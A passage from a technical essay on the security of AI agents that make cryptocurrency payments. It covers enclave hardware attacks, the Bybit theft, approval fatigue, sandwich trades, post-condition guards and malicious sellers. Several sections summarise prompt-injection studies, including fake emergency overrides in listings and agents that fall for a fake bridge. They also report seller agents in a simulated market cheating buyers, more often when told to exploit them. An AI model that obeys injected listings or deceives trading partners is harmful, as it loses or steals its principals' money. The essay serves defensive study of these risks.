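|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Reads encrypted data on its way to and from memory | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Redirects memory addresses while the machine runs | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Reads encrypted data, as in WireTap | Under $1,000 |

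The costs of the first two attacks come from The Hacker News (2025). All three require access to the motherboard, and TEE.fail also requires a modified operating system.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to deterministic encryption. Under a given key, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees a ciphertext repeat therefore knows that the data repeated, and can gradually build a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to their contents. An earlier Intel design for personal computers prevented this by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of poor performance.

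The attacks threaten a payment agent in two ways. On AMD machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard implementation of ECDSA, the type of signature that Ethereum accounts use. An attacker could take the private key from the research firm's signer in the same way. On Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, they extracted the attestation key. WireTap had done the same on older machines within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek. With an attestation key, an attacker can forge a report for a program that isn't in an enclave. The report would pass the firm's checks, and the firm would send its private key to the attacker. In either case, the firm could lose all 5,000 USDC at once.

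The manufacturers consider such attacks out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel (2025) responded similarly to WireTap and Battering RAM, though it noted that an integrity feature in its newer processors partly protects against redirected addresses. Intel later said its position remained the same after *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the encryption with a software update.

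This position is somewhat reasonable, since an attacker has to open the server. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory. But the position still requires customers to trust a cloud company not to tamper with its machines, even if they distrust the software it runs on them. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped to develop Battering RAM, suggests that maintenance staff or a government might have the necessary access.

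The assumption is much weaker on blockchain networks that let anyone run an enclave at home and join by presenting an attestation. There the enclave is supposed to guard against its own operator, who has unsupervised physical access to the machine. Some of these networks have started to check that a machine is in a known data centre. The research firm could reasonably rely on an enclave at a large cloud company, but not on one run by a stranger, who could recover the cost of the equipment by stealing 5,000 USDC from a single account.

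Location checks don't help against an attack that works entirely through software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root attestation secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attack requires full control of the host's software and firmware, but not physical access. The attacker can then forge a report for any firmware version, so requiring a recent version doesn't help. AMD replied that it did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. The firm can protect itself by refusing attestations from Milan processors, which it can identify from AMD's certificates.

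### What the Bybit signers approved

Enclaves can't verify that the firm wants a payment, so many designs require a person to approve unusual ones. Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, summarises this approach as "Agents Propose, Humans Sign". The agent can search, compare options and draft a payment, but only a person can sign it, on a device that keeps the key away from the agent's computer. He argues that moving the agent to a separate computer isn't enough, because that computer is still online and can't reliably show a person what they are approving. Ledger sells such devices, but the argument is sound as long as the device shows the real transaction and the person understands it.

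On February 21, 2025, thieves emptied a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), put the loss at about $1.5 billion. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) put it at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ETH.

Bybit's wallet was a smart contract that required signatures from at least three people. The signers used a web interface called Safe{Wallet}. The thieves compromised the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and altered the interface's code so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, the interface sent a different message to their signing devices. That message replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one belonging to the thieves,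 who could then withdraw everything.

The thieves did not need to steal any of the signers' keys. Requiring three signatures did not help, because all the signers relied on the same interface and the thieves could deceive them all by compromising it.

Rivas and colleagues could not establish exactly what the signers' devices displayed. They reconstructed how the two messages would have appeared on common wallets and found that a careful reader could have spotted the difference. But most of the message was a long string of code, and Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type a month earlier. Some devices can't display such messages at all, so their users have to sign blind. Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet contract that permits only transfers, which a device could show in plain language. They also think an independent check against fixed rules might have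 stopped the theft.

The research firm is in a better position because a USDC payment contains little more than a recipient, an amount and an expiry time. The approver's device can display all three if it reads them from the message it is about to sign. If it instead displays a summary written by the agent runtime, an intruder can make a payment of 4,990 USDC to a stranger look like 20 USDC for shipping prices. Even an accurate display may not be enough, since few people would recognise a seller's address. The device should show a name from the firm's own list, and a clear warning if the address isn't on it.

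### How often reviewers notice

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of requests to run individual commands. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted, which suggests that they pay more attention to decisions they find meaningful.

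Anthropic also tested reviewers directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used the study to justify replacing human approval with an automated reviewer. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. And a large payment to an unknown address is probably easier to recognise than a dangerous command. But even if the firm's approver did several times better than the testers, many bad requests would still get through.

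Approval fatigue matters for designs like AESP, where a person can approve a payment that has failed the gate's checks. One careless approval could cost the firm all 5,000 USDC. An intruder could cause fatigue deliberately by submitting dozens of harmless requests before the one that empties the account. A fingerprint scan wouldn't help, since it confirms who approved the payment but not whether they read the request. The firm could set a spending limit that nobody can override from the approval screen.

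Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. It did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns against replacing careful human review with the reviewer when the stakes are high.

Two features of that reviewer would also suit payments. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. A human approver could likewise see the payment without the agent's reasons for it. The system also stops the agent and calls a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. If the research firm froze its agent after three rejected payments, an intruder would have fewer chances to get a payment past a careless approver.

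### The cost in speed

Human approval is too slow when an agent makes thousands of small payments. If the firm's agent spent its 500 USDC a day on purchases of 20 USDC, someone would have to approve 25 payments, which is manageable. If it bought data at 10 cents a request, someone would have to approve 5,000. At ten seconds each, that would take almost 14 hours, longer than the 12 hours a day in which the agent may spend. Wang argues more generally that requiring approval for every API call defeats the purpose of delegation.

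People also avoid approvals that interrupt them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent started with permission checks turned off. Requiring a person to approve everything may therefore protect less than requiring approval for only a few important decisions. Guillemet's argument is mostly about high-value actions, although his slogan isn't limited to them.

If the firm gave the agent only about 500 USDC at a time, it could apply that slogan to deposits instead of purchases. The rest of the money would stay in an account that only a hardware wallet can spend from, and a person would approve one deposit where they might have approved 5,000 purchases. Every deposit would go to the same address, so a false one would be easier to notice. But the agent would have to stop buying whenever the money ran out and nobody was available to sign.

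## Changes on the blockchain between check and execution

A transaction can harm the principal even if the policy gate works, nobody has stolen the key and the approver reads the screen carefully. The blockchain's state can change after the gate and the approver check the transaction but before the network executes it. This change is called state drift.

Drift hardly affects the research firm while its agent makes only fixed USDC payments. It would matter if the agent also exchanged tokens, for instance to buy ETH for gas, because the result of an exchange depends on what other people do first.

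### What an attacker can change

*Proof-Gated Signing*, a September 2026 paper by the independent researcher Bravish Ghosh, assumes an adversary who can make the agent propose any transaction and can read pending transactions. Unlike the on-chain observer, this adversary can also send transactions. After the check but before the agent's transaction executes, it can trade ahead of the agent, replace the code of a contract it administers, or change the settings of a token it owns.

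Many contracts let an administrator replace their code without changing their address. An exchange contract could therefore work correctly when the gate tests it and keep the money a few seconds later. The owner of a token with a transfer fee might also raise the fee from 1% to 90% after the check. In both cases, the gate's description of the blockchain was correct at the time of the check.

Thieves have already used this gap to steal from people. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a victim who lost 143.45 ETH, then worth about $460,000, on a phishing site. The victim's wallet simulated the transaction against the blockchain's current state, and the preview showed a tiny payment to the victim. The thieves then changed the contract's state. The victim signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction emptied the wallet.

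A second simulation just before signing would probably have exposed that change, but not a change made after signing. *WalletProbe* (2025) found that attackers could mislead all ten wallet extensions that offered simulations. The extensions simulate each transaction on its own, so they cannot account for another transaction that an attacker places ahead of it in the same block.

Agents have the same weakness outside blockchains. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studied agents that check a file or a web service's response, then act on it after somebody has changed it. Three countermeasures together reduced the share of runs with this flaw only from 12% to 8%. A smart contract has an advantage because it can check a result and cancel the whole transaction in one step that nobody can interrupt.

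### The sandwich trade

The most common way to profit from someone else's pending transaction is to trade around it. A decentralised exchange typically holds two tokens in a pool and sets the price by a formula. In the simplest design, the product of the two balances stays constant, so each purchase of ETH makes the next one more expensive.

Front-running means placing a transaction ahead of a pending one to profit from its effect. In a sandwich trade, the attacker buys before the victim and sells after the victim's purchase has pushed the price up further. Suppose a pool contains 1,000,000 USDC and 500 ETH, which implies a price of $2,000 per ETH, and an agent wants to exchange 10,000 USDC. If nobody interferes and the pool charges no fee, the agent gets 4.95 ETH. The table shows what happens if an attacker trades first.

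| Step | Trade | USDC in the pool afterwards | ETH in the pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1,000,000 | 500.00 |
| Front-run | The attacker pays 100,000 USDC for 45.45 ETH | 1,100,000 | 454.55 |
| Agent's swap | The agent pays 10,000 USDC for 4.10 ETH | 1,110,000 | 450.45 |
| Back-run | The attacker sells 45.45 ETH for 101,742 USDC | 1,008,258 | 495.90 |

The agent gets 0.86 ETH less than it expected, a loss of about $1,710, and the attacker makes 1,742 USDC. If the pool charged a typical 0.3% fee on each trade, the attacker would still make roughly 1,190 USDC before gas.

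The usual protection is a minimum output, which makes the swap fail if the trader would receive less than a set amount. If the minimum is 1% below the expected output, the attacker in this example could spend only about 5,000 USDC on the front-run and would make about $70 after fees. But the agent normally writes the minimum into the transaction, so a hijacked agent can set it to zero.

Losses can be far larger than 17%. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a trader who tried to exchange 220,000 USDC for another dollar stablecoin in March 2025 and received about 5,000.

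### How often sandwiches happen

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) counted about 1.79 million sandwich attacks on trades from Ethereum's public mempool between July 2023 and June 2026. The daily number fell sharply over that period. The public mempool's share of swaps also fell, from 60% to less than 20%, because most traders now send their transactions through private channels. A private channel passes a transaction directly to the companies that assemble blocks, so strangers do not see it while it waits.

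Public dashboards can greatly exaggerate the losses. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an article on the Flashbots forum, examined one dashboard's figures for 30 days in early 2026. Three trades in nearly worthless tokens accounted for about 99% of the reported profits. The dashboard reported a loss of $1.79 million for one victim who had exchanged $1.44. After correcting those three trades, the article put the average effect on a sandwiched trade at about $22, compared with the $98 implied by the dashboard's figures. Flashbots runs private channels, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the three trades on the ledger.

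### How much private channels help

Alqithami argues that agents should treat the public mempool as hostile, and a private channel is the easiest way to avoid it. The available figures suggest that private channels help a great deal. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) confirmed 123,030 sandwich-attack victims among public transactions in November and December 2024, and 3,126 among private ones. Given its swap counts, that is about one in 30 public swaps and one in 2,800 private swaps. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of private channels, since many private swaps come from professional traders who would be difficult targets anyway.

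The private victims still lost $409,236, and a single bot carried out nearly two thirds of the attacks. Heimbach and colleagues used stricter criteria over three years and found 30,607 private sandwich attacks on Ethereum by seven bots, which all seem to belong to one operator.

Some private trades probably leak through order-flow auctions. These auctions show a pending trade to other traders, who bid for the right to trade immediately after it. The user gets part of the winning bid. The auction service rejects bids that would harm the user, but a bidder who has seen the trade may be able to attack it by another route. About two thirds of the victims of successful private attacks appeared in the records of at least one auction, although this does not prove the auction was the source of the leak.

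An observer can also learn more from watching two auctions than from watching either alone. One service that Heimbach and colleagues studied publishes selected details of each trade with a scrambled identifier. Another mixes real trades with decoys and removes some of the details. The observer can scramble the second service's identifiers in the same way and look for matches with the first. Matches show which trades are real and fill in missing details.

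A private trade can also become public by accident. If the network discards a block after it is published, anyone can read the trades inside before they enter another block. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,576 sandwich attacks on trades that had probably leaked this way.

The risk varies widely between blockchains. Over the same three years, attackers made about $345 million after fees from 28 million sandwiches on Solana, which has no public mempool. On Base, which carries most of the x402 payments described earlier, Heimbach and colleagues found 1,889 sandwiches that earned attackers $2,416. Gogol and colleagues also found little sign of profitable sandwiches on Base and four similar chains in 2025. They estimate that an attacker there has a 5% to 20% chance of getting one trade in before the victim's and the other in after it.

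One group of attacks on Base coincided with a software bug that exposed pending transactions. In other attacks, the victims traded so predictably that attackers could guess their next trades without a leak. An agent that buys the same amount of the same token at 09:00 every day could be equally easy to exploit. A private channel also doesn't protect against an upgraded contract or a raised token fee, so the principal still needs a limit on the result of the transaction.

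### Proof-Gated Signing, step by step

*Proof-Gated Signing* limits the result with post-conditions, which are requirements on a transaction's outcome. If the outcome breaks one of them, the transaction reverts, meaning that the blockchain undoes everything it did except charge for gas. The design needs a smart-contract wallet and a guard, a program that sits between the agent and the private key and serves as the policy gate. The guard handles each proposed transaction in five steps:

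1. It simulates the transaction on a local copy of the blockchain and then discards the result.
2. It extracts the effects on the wallet: the change in each token balance, the payments that approved payees received, any allowances that remain, and the ownership of any contracts the wallet owns.
3. It checks the policy for every price in a band, which runs from 0.5% below to 0.5% above the current price in the tests. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, looks for any prices at which the transaction would break the policy. If it finds some, the guard refuses to sign and reports them to the agent.
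4. It compiles post-conditions from the simulated effects. The wallet may pay out no more than it did in the simulation, and it must receive at least 99% of what it received there. The solver then has to prove that every outcome within these bounds satisfies the policy. If the proof fails, the guard tries again with 100% in place of 99%, and if that fails too, it refuses to sign.
5. It signs a call that makes the wallet execute the transaction and check the post-conditions atomically, that is, as one indivisible operation.

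In the earlier example, the simulated swap of 10,000 USDC returns 4.95 ETH. The post-conditions therefore let the wallet's USDC balance fall by at most 10,000 and require its ETH balance to rise by at least 4.90. In the sandwich attack, the agent would receive only 4.10 ETH, so the wallet would revert the swap and the principal would lose only the gas fee.

A minimum output would have stopped this attack too, but the guard sets the bounds itself and covers the whole wallet. If a hijacked agent hid a small transfer to a thief inside an otherwise normal swap, the swap could still meet its minimum output, but it would break the guard's policy.

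### How much one transaction may lose

The policy has structural rules and a value rule. The structural rules restrict who can receive money, forbid leaving an allowance with an untrusted address, stop any contract the wallet owns from changing hands, and block transfers of tokens that have no known price. The value rule is

L ≤ sV + f

where V is the value that leaves the wallet, excluding payments to approved payees, and L is the part of V that does not come back. The tests used s = 3% and f = $25. The percentage allows for ordinary trading costs, and the fixed amount keeps the guard from refusing very small trades.

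At current prices, and ignoring the price band and the 1% tolerance, a $10,000 swap may lose up to 0.03 × $10,000 + $25 = $325. A swap that returns $9,700 loses $300 and passes, while one that returns $9,650 loses $350 and fails.

The real guard is stricter because of the band. In the worst case, the tokens the wallet gives up are worth 0.5% more than their current price and the tokens it receives are worth 0.5% less. The swap that returned $9,700 then loses $10,050 − $9,651.50 = $398.50, which exceeds the $326.50 limit, so the guard would refuse it. A $10,000 swap has to return at least about $9,772 to pass.

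A second rule limits the total loss over a session:

W_spent + L ≤ W_max

Here W_spent is what the agent has already lost and W_max is the session budget, $5,000 in the tests. An attacker could send the agent to a bad exchange where each $10,000 swap loses $180. Each swap satisfies the first rule, but after 27 of them the loss is $4,860, and the guard blocks the next because it would bring the total to $5,040. The budget limits these in-policy losses but does not prevent them. Each new session brings a new budget, so an attacker who can make the agent start one can steal again.

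### The theorem and what it trusts

Let c be the list of minimum balance changes in the post-conditions, Δ the changes that actually happen, and p the prices. In step 4 the solver proves that, for every p in the band and every Δ ≥ c,

L(Δ, p) ≤ sV(c, p) + f and W_spent + L(Δ, p) ≤ W_max.

The wallet reverts any transaction whose result does not satisfy Δ ≥ c. Any transaction that completes therefore satisfies both rules, whatever happened on the blockchain after the simulation. The theorem also guarantees that approved payees receive at least the amounts the guard credited to them, that checked allowances stay within their caps, and that the wallet keeps ownership of its contracts.

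This result depends on five trusted components.

| Trusted component | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The guard's code and its control of the private key | The agent signs a transaction without post-conditions |
| The wallet contract's code | A transaction completes even though it breaks a post-condition |
| The contracts of the tokens the guard tracks | A token reports a balance the wallet does not have |
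| The price source, which must be accurate to within the band | The guard underestimates a loss |
| The policy | The proof is correct, but the rules permit the theft |

The first row is again mandatory mediation. Even if all five components hold, the structural rules are weaker than the value rule when the blockchain's state changes between check and execution. For example, the guard checks some ETH transfers inside other contracts only during simulation, and it cannot cap an allowance it has never detected.

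Ghosh acknowledges that the solver isn't strictly necessary for this policy, because the worst case is always at one extreme of the prices and outcomes, so a short handwritten check could test those extremes. The solver would become useful with more complicated rules, such as a minimum total holding of stablecoins. The wallet's final check provides most of the protection against drift.

### Results on 260 scenarios

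Ghosh designed both the defence and the tests, which ran on a local test blockchain. The tests consist of 140 attacks in 14 families and 120 benign cases in 12 families, with ten variants per family. An attack counts as prevented if no value reaches the attacker and the wallet keeps its contracts. This measure doesn't depend on the guard's own policy.

| Defence | Attacks prevented | Benign cases passed | Total taken by attackers |
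|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Simulation and policy check, no post-conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Static allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% (131 of 140) | 97.5% (117 of 120) | $42,000 |

Fifty of the attacks used state drift, and none gained the attacker anything under Proof-Gated Signing. The simulation-based check missed all 50. The allowlist missed 40 and stopped the other 10 only because the upgraded exchange was not on the list.

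In 40 of the drift attacks, a post-condition made the transaction revert. Ten of these attacks raised a token's fee just before a payment. The wallet would have sent the intended amount, so its own balance would have looked right, but the payee would have received only 10% to 70% of the money. A version of the guard that did not check the payee's balance let all ten through.

In the remaining ten, the attacker read the post-conditions in the mempool and looked for a sandwich that would satisfy them. No profitable one existed, although the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 per scenario from an unprotected wallet. This result depends on pool and trade sizes. In the invented pool above, an attacker could still make about $70 within a 1% tolerance. Ghosh estimates that an informed attacker could in general take up to about 1% of what the wallet should receive, so a principal who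 raises the tolerance to avoid failed trades also raises the possible loss.

The nine attacks that succeeded were all slow drains through an exchange that paid slightly too little. Each swap lost about 1.8%, and the session budget eventually stopped the drains. In the tenth variant, the first swap was over the limit. The overall figure of 93.6% therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks. A second family of slow drains with the same results would have lowered it to 88%.

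The three benign cases that the guard refused were swaps of $100,000 to $117,000 that cost 2.2% to 2.6%. Those costs are below 3% at current prices but too high at the worst prices in the band. Longer sessions led to more refusals. Across five sessions of 40 random legitimate transactions each, the guard refused 17 of 200. Nine of those refusals were due to the budget, which counts ordinary trading costs as losses. These costs built up over 23 to 31 transactions. An active trading agent would need a larger budget, which would also let a slow drain take more.

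The checks added about 41,000 gas to a typical transaction. That much gas costs around ten cents when Ethereum fees are low and three dollars when the network is busy. The checks took a median of less than a fifth of a second.

These results are good evidence that post-conditions stop the kinds of drift tested, since the mechanism is simple and each family shows it working, but only weak evidence of how many real attacks the guard would stop. Ghosh tried to offset the conflict of interest by adding three families aimed at the guard's weak points, one of which exposed the payment accounting flaw described earlier. But nobody outside the project has written attacks to test the guard, and Ghosh did not measure how often real transactions drift enough to matter.

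### Reviewing models and live agents

Ghosh also tested a Claude model as a reviewer on 120 of the scenarios. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks, whether or not it saw the simulation's results. With the results, it caught a fake exchange in all five cases instead of one. But it also approved the attack that replaces an exchange's code after the check in all five cases instead of two, because the simulation had run before the change and looked clean. Five cases are too few to estimate the size of this effect, but it seems likely to be general, because a reviewer who takes a simulation as proof of what will happen has no reason to worry about changes after the check.

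The reviewer flagged large swaps with a minimum output of zero before anyone had attacked them, which the simulation did not. A reviewing model could therefore be a useful addition to post-conditions, though it would also refuse some harmless trades.

The small live trial described earlier consisted of 20 episodes with Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, both of which fell for a fake bridge. Haiku also reported trying to follow two other injections, which would have granted a thief an allowance and given away a contract. A safety filter in the agent runtime stopped both before they reached the guard. None of the trial's attacks used drift, so it is better evidence of what agents propose than of whether post-conditions work.

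### Post-conditions built into a blockchain

A principal who uses Proof-Gated Signing has to move the money into a special wallet contract. Some blockchains offer every account a simpler version. Stacks' *Post-conditions* describes a feature that cancels a transaction if the assets sent differ from what the user specified. The feature does not check what anyone receives, so it would miss the token fee that takes most of a payment before it reaches the payee.

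Ethereum has no equivalent yet. The draft proposal *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) would let a transaction end with an assertion. This read-only check could examine every change to balances, code and stored data, and undo the transaction if something is wrong. The wallet would have to reject any transaction without the assertion, since otherwise a hijacked agent could leave it out.

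The draft also warns against taking reference values from the blockchain at the moment of the check. An assertion that looks up the price of ETH after the swap could read a price that the transaction itself has moved. The minimum acceptable amount should therefore be fixed when the transaction is signed, as in Ghosh's design. An assertion applies only to the transaction that contains it, so it does not restrict allowances the agent granted earlier.

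## Malicious counterparties in selection, bargaining and delivery

A payment can satisfy every post-condition and still buy nothing useful. Suppose the research firm's agent pays a listed seller 20 USDC for a file of current shipping prices, but the file contains last year's prices. The firm has lost 20 USDC even though the policy gate correctly approved the payment and nobody tampered with it.

A malicious counterparty is a buyer, seller, agent or contract that cheats using only its ordinary rights in a trade, which are to list goods, make or refuse offers, deliver, and dispute. It controls nothing that belongs to the principal. Wang focuses mainly on cheating during negotiation and escrow, but cheating can start earlier, while the agent is choosing a seller.

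### Telling a cheat from an injector

A malicious counterparty does not need prompt injection. Injection would fail against an agent that never obeys the text it reads and treats all of it as claims that may be false, but a counterparty could still cheat that agent.

A seller can still deceive an agent with a false product claim, such as "updated daily" on a stale file, because the agent can't see the file before paying. Hiding an instruction in the listing that tells agents to choose this seller above all others does not work, and a seller who tries it is acting as an injector, even though it is entitled to publish a listing.

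A persuasive but true message is harder to classify. If a seller warns that its price will rise at noon, and it does, nobody has cheated. The firm may still lose money if the warning rushes its agent into a bad purchase, but that loss comes from a weakness in the agent, and a penalty for lying would not deter a seller who told the truth.

A contract that works as expected until someone pays it is a malicious counterparty, because the agent didn't follow any instructions from an attacker. Post-conditions help if the contract changes before the payment executes and the change alters the payment's result, but not if the contract receives the agreed sum and later doesn't release the goods.

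The distinction matters because the defences differ. Making a model more resistant to injection does not make it better at detecting a stale file. Defending against lies about goods requires evidence about the goods or a penalty for lying.

### Winning the agent's choice

x402 has a public catalogue of paid services, called Bazaar, that agents can search for sellers. Li and colleagues built a similar search from another public catalogue. It returned up to ten listings that best matched a query, and a language model chose one. They ran 15 queries in each of 12 categories with three models.

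In one test of 540 decisions, the attacker added one listing per category, with a name and description written to appeal to a model. MiniMax-M2.7 chose it 71.8% of the time, GPT-5.3 69.4% and Sonnet 4.5 68.8%. In another test of 1,620 decisions, the attacker added realistic listings under false identities (Sybils). On average, the three models chose an attacker's listing 27.5% of the time with one false identity, 49% with three and 60.2% with five.

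Li and colleagues give no selection rate for an unmanipulated market, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to the attack. A random choice from ten listings would pick a particular listing 10% of the time and one of a given five 50% of the time. Five false identities did only slightly better than chance, while one well-written listing was chosen seven times as often as chance would predict. An attacker with five false identities also did worse against more competition, winning 93.3% of choices in document generation on every model but only 13% to 20% in the crowded cryptocurrency category.

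The experiment ended before any payment, so it measured how easily a seller can attract agents, not how much they would lose. Attracting agents is not itself theft, and honest sellers can write appealing descriptions too. But the attack costs almost nothing apart from hosting and domain names, and flooding may be hard to distinguish from normal business. In an April 2026 snapshot of the live registry, a single domain accounted for 77.5% of the 13,760 services. Showing only one result per domain would stop crude flooding, but not the attack in the experiment, where each false identity had its own domain.

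The research firm's list of ten recipients keeps newcomers out but also prevents the agent from finding a better seller. If a manager adds sellers that the agent recommends, the agent's bias again affects which sellers it can pay.

### Fake awards and fast replies

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which assistant agents bought from agents representing restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions: invented awards or popularity, scare stories about competitors, or one of two injected instructions. The stronger instruction was a fake emergency override reporting a disease outbreak at a rival.

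| Model | False claims and scare stories | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger one |
| GPT-4o | Payments to the manipulator rose | Often took every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B | Payments rose, especially for fake awards and popularity | Often took every payment |

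These models are more than a year old, and the best ones already resisted nearly all the manipulation in the test. But simply replying first gave a counterparty an advantage with every model. Agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest to manipulate, accepted it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 favored the first proposal least, but when choosing contractors it still accepted the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

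A seller can exploit this without lying, by answering quickly and charging more than slower competitors would. Training a model to detect deception wouldn't help, because the seller isn't deceiving anyone. A simple remedy would be ordinary code that withholds all proposals from the model until several have arrived or a fixed time has passed.

When the search returned 100 sellers instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra conversations bring in more poor offers early on, which the agents then accept. If so, an attacker could harm buyers by flooding a catalogue, even if no buyer chose the attacker.

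### Unequal bargainers

Once the agent has chosen a seller, it may have to negotiate the price. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget.

A narrower comparison used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak ones. Weak buyers paid a strong seller 1.1% to 2.1% more than a strong buyer did. Weak sellers got 6.9% to 14.1% less from a strong buyer than a strong seller did. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property dominates these percentages, and they are weak evidence for what would happen with a file that costs 20 USDC. The comparison also includes only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

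Sellers often asked for the buyer's budget early, and many buyers revealed it although their instructions told them not to unless necessary. The seller then moved its price toward that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never paid above retail. But agents with larger budgets generally bargained less. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

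Telling an agent its spending limit can therefore raise the price it pays. The research firm's agent might treat 100 USDC as a reasonable price for a 20 USDC file because that is its limit. The policy gate enforces the limits even if they aren't in the agent's instructions, so the firm could leave them out. It would also have to withhold one of AESP's standard tools, which lets an agent look up its remaining budget.

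Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested trading between agents running on stronger and weaker models. In December 2025, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Other runs gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

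The people with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and those with Opus rated theirs 4.05. These ratings suggest that having a person review finished deals is poor protection against overpaying, because the reviewer can't see the price a better agent would have obtained. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or sales. However, this was a friendly market among colleagues, so it doesn't show what a hostile seller could achieve.

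A newer model may not close the gap, because the seller can upgrade too. In supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models captured more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that exploitable biases persisted in the most advanced models it tested. The firm can use recent quotes to set a maximum price for each kind of purchase, which turns part of the bargaining problem into a rule the gate can enforce.

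### Sellers that promise what they don't have

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents cheat after a deal. They simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents for 30 days, then continued it for seven more days with 20 of the agents switched to a new model and new instructions. They did 45 runs, one for each combination of three starting markets, five models and three sets of instructions.

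Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was missing or in worse condition than the seller had claimed. When the instructions told agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4% overall and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, and most of the increase came from items the sellers had never held.

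The 15.4% figure is perhaps more worrying for a buyer, since nobody had told those agents to cheat. All five models also tried to promise one item to several buyers, which the market's design made easy because accepting an offer didn't reserve the item. According to *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), earlier studies repeatedly found that agents become less honest when honesty costs them money. A threat model should therefore count a careless seller agent as a malicious counterparty, whatever its owner intended.

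The market's own records didn't show the problem because a deal counted as complete once both sides confirmed it, and agents sometimes confirmed before the goods were due.

### What two signatures prove

To protect against a dishonest seller, AESP has both agents sign a commitment. Its nine fields are the buyer, the seller, the item, the price, the currency, a delivery deadline, an arbitrator, whether the deal needs escrow, and a one-time number. Before signing for the buyer, the policy gate checks the price and currency as it would for a payment. The seller then signs the same data, and an escrow contract can verify both signatures.

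Afterwards, neither side can change the terms or plausibly deny having agreed to them. But the item field is only text, so if it reads "shipping prices, September", a file of random numbers with that title arguably fits. AESP also holds no money and runs no escrow, so the commitment is enforced only if another system acts on it.

The seller has a small advantage because the buyer signs first and none of the nine fields sets an expiry time for the buyer's signature. A seller could wait and sign only if the market price has fallen below the agreed one. Either side can cancel before the money enters escrow, but the buyer's signature still exists after a cancellation, so the escrow contract should reject commitments that arrive late or that the buyer has cancelled.

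### Why fair exchange needs a third party or deposits

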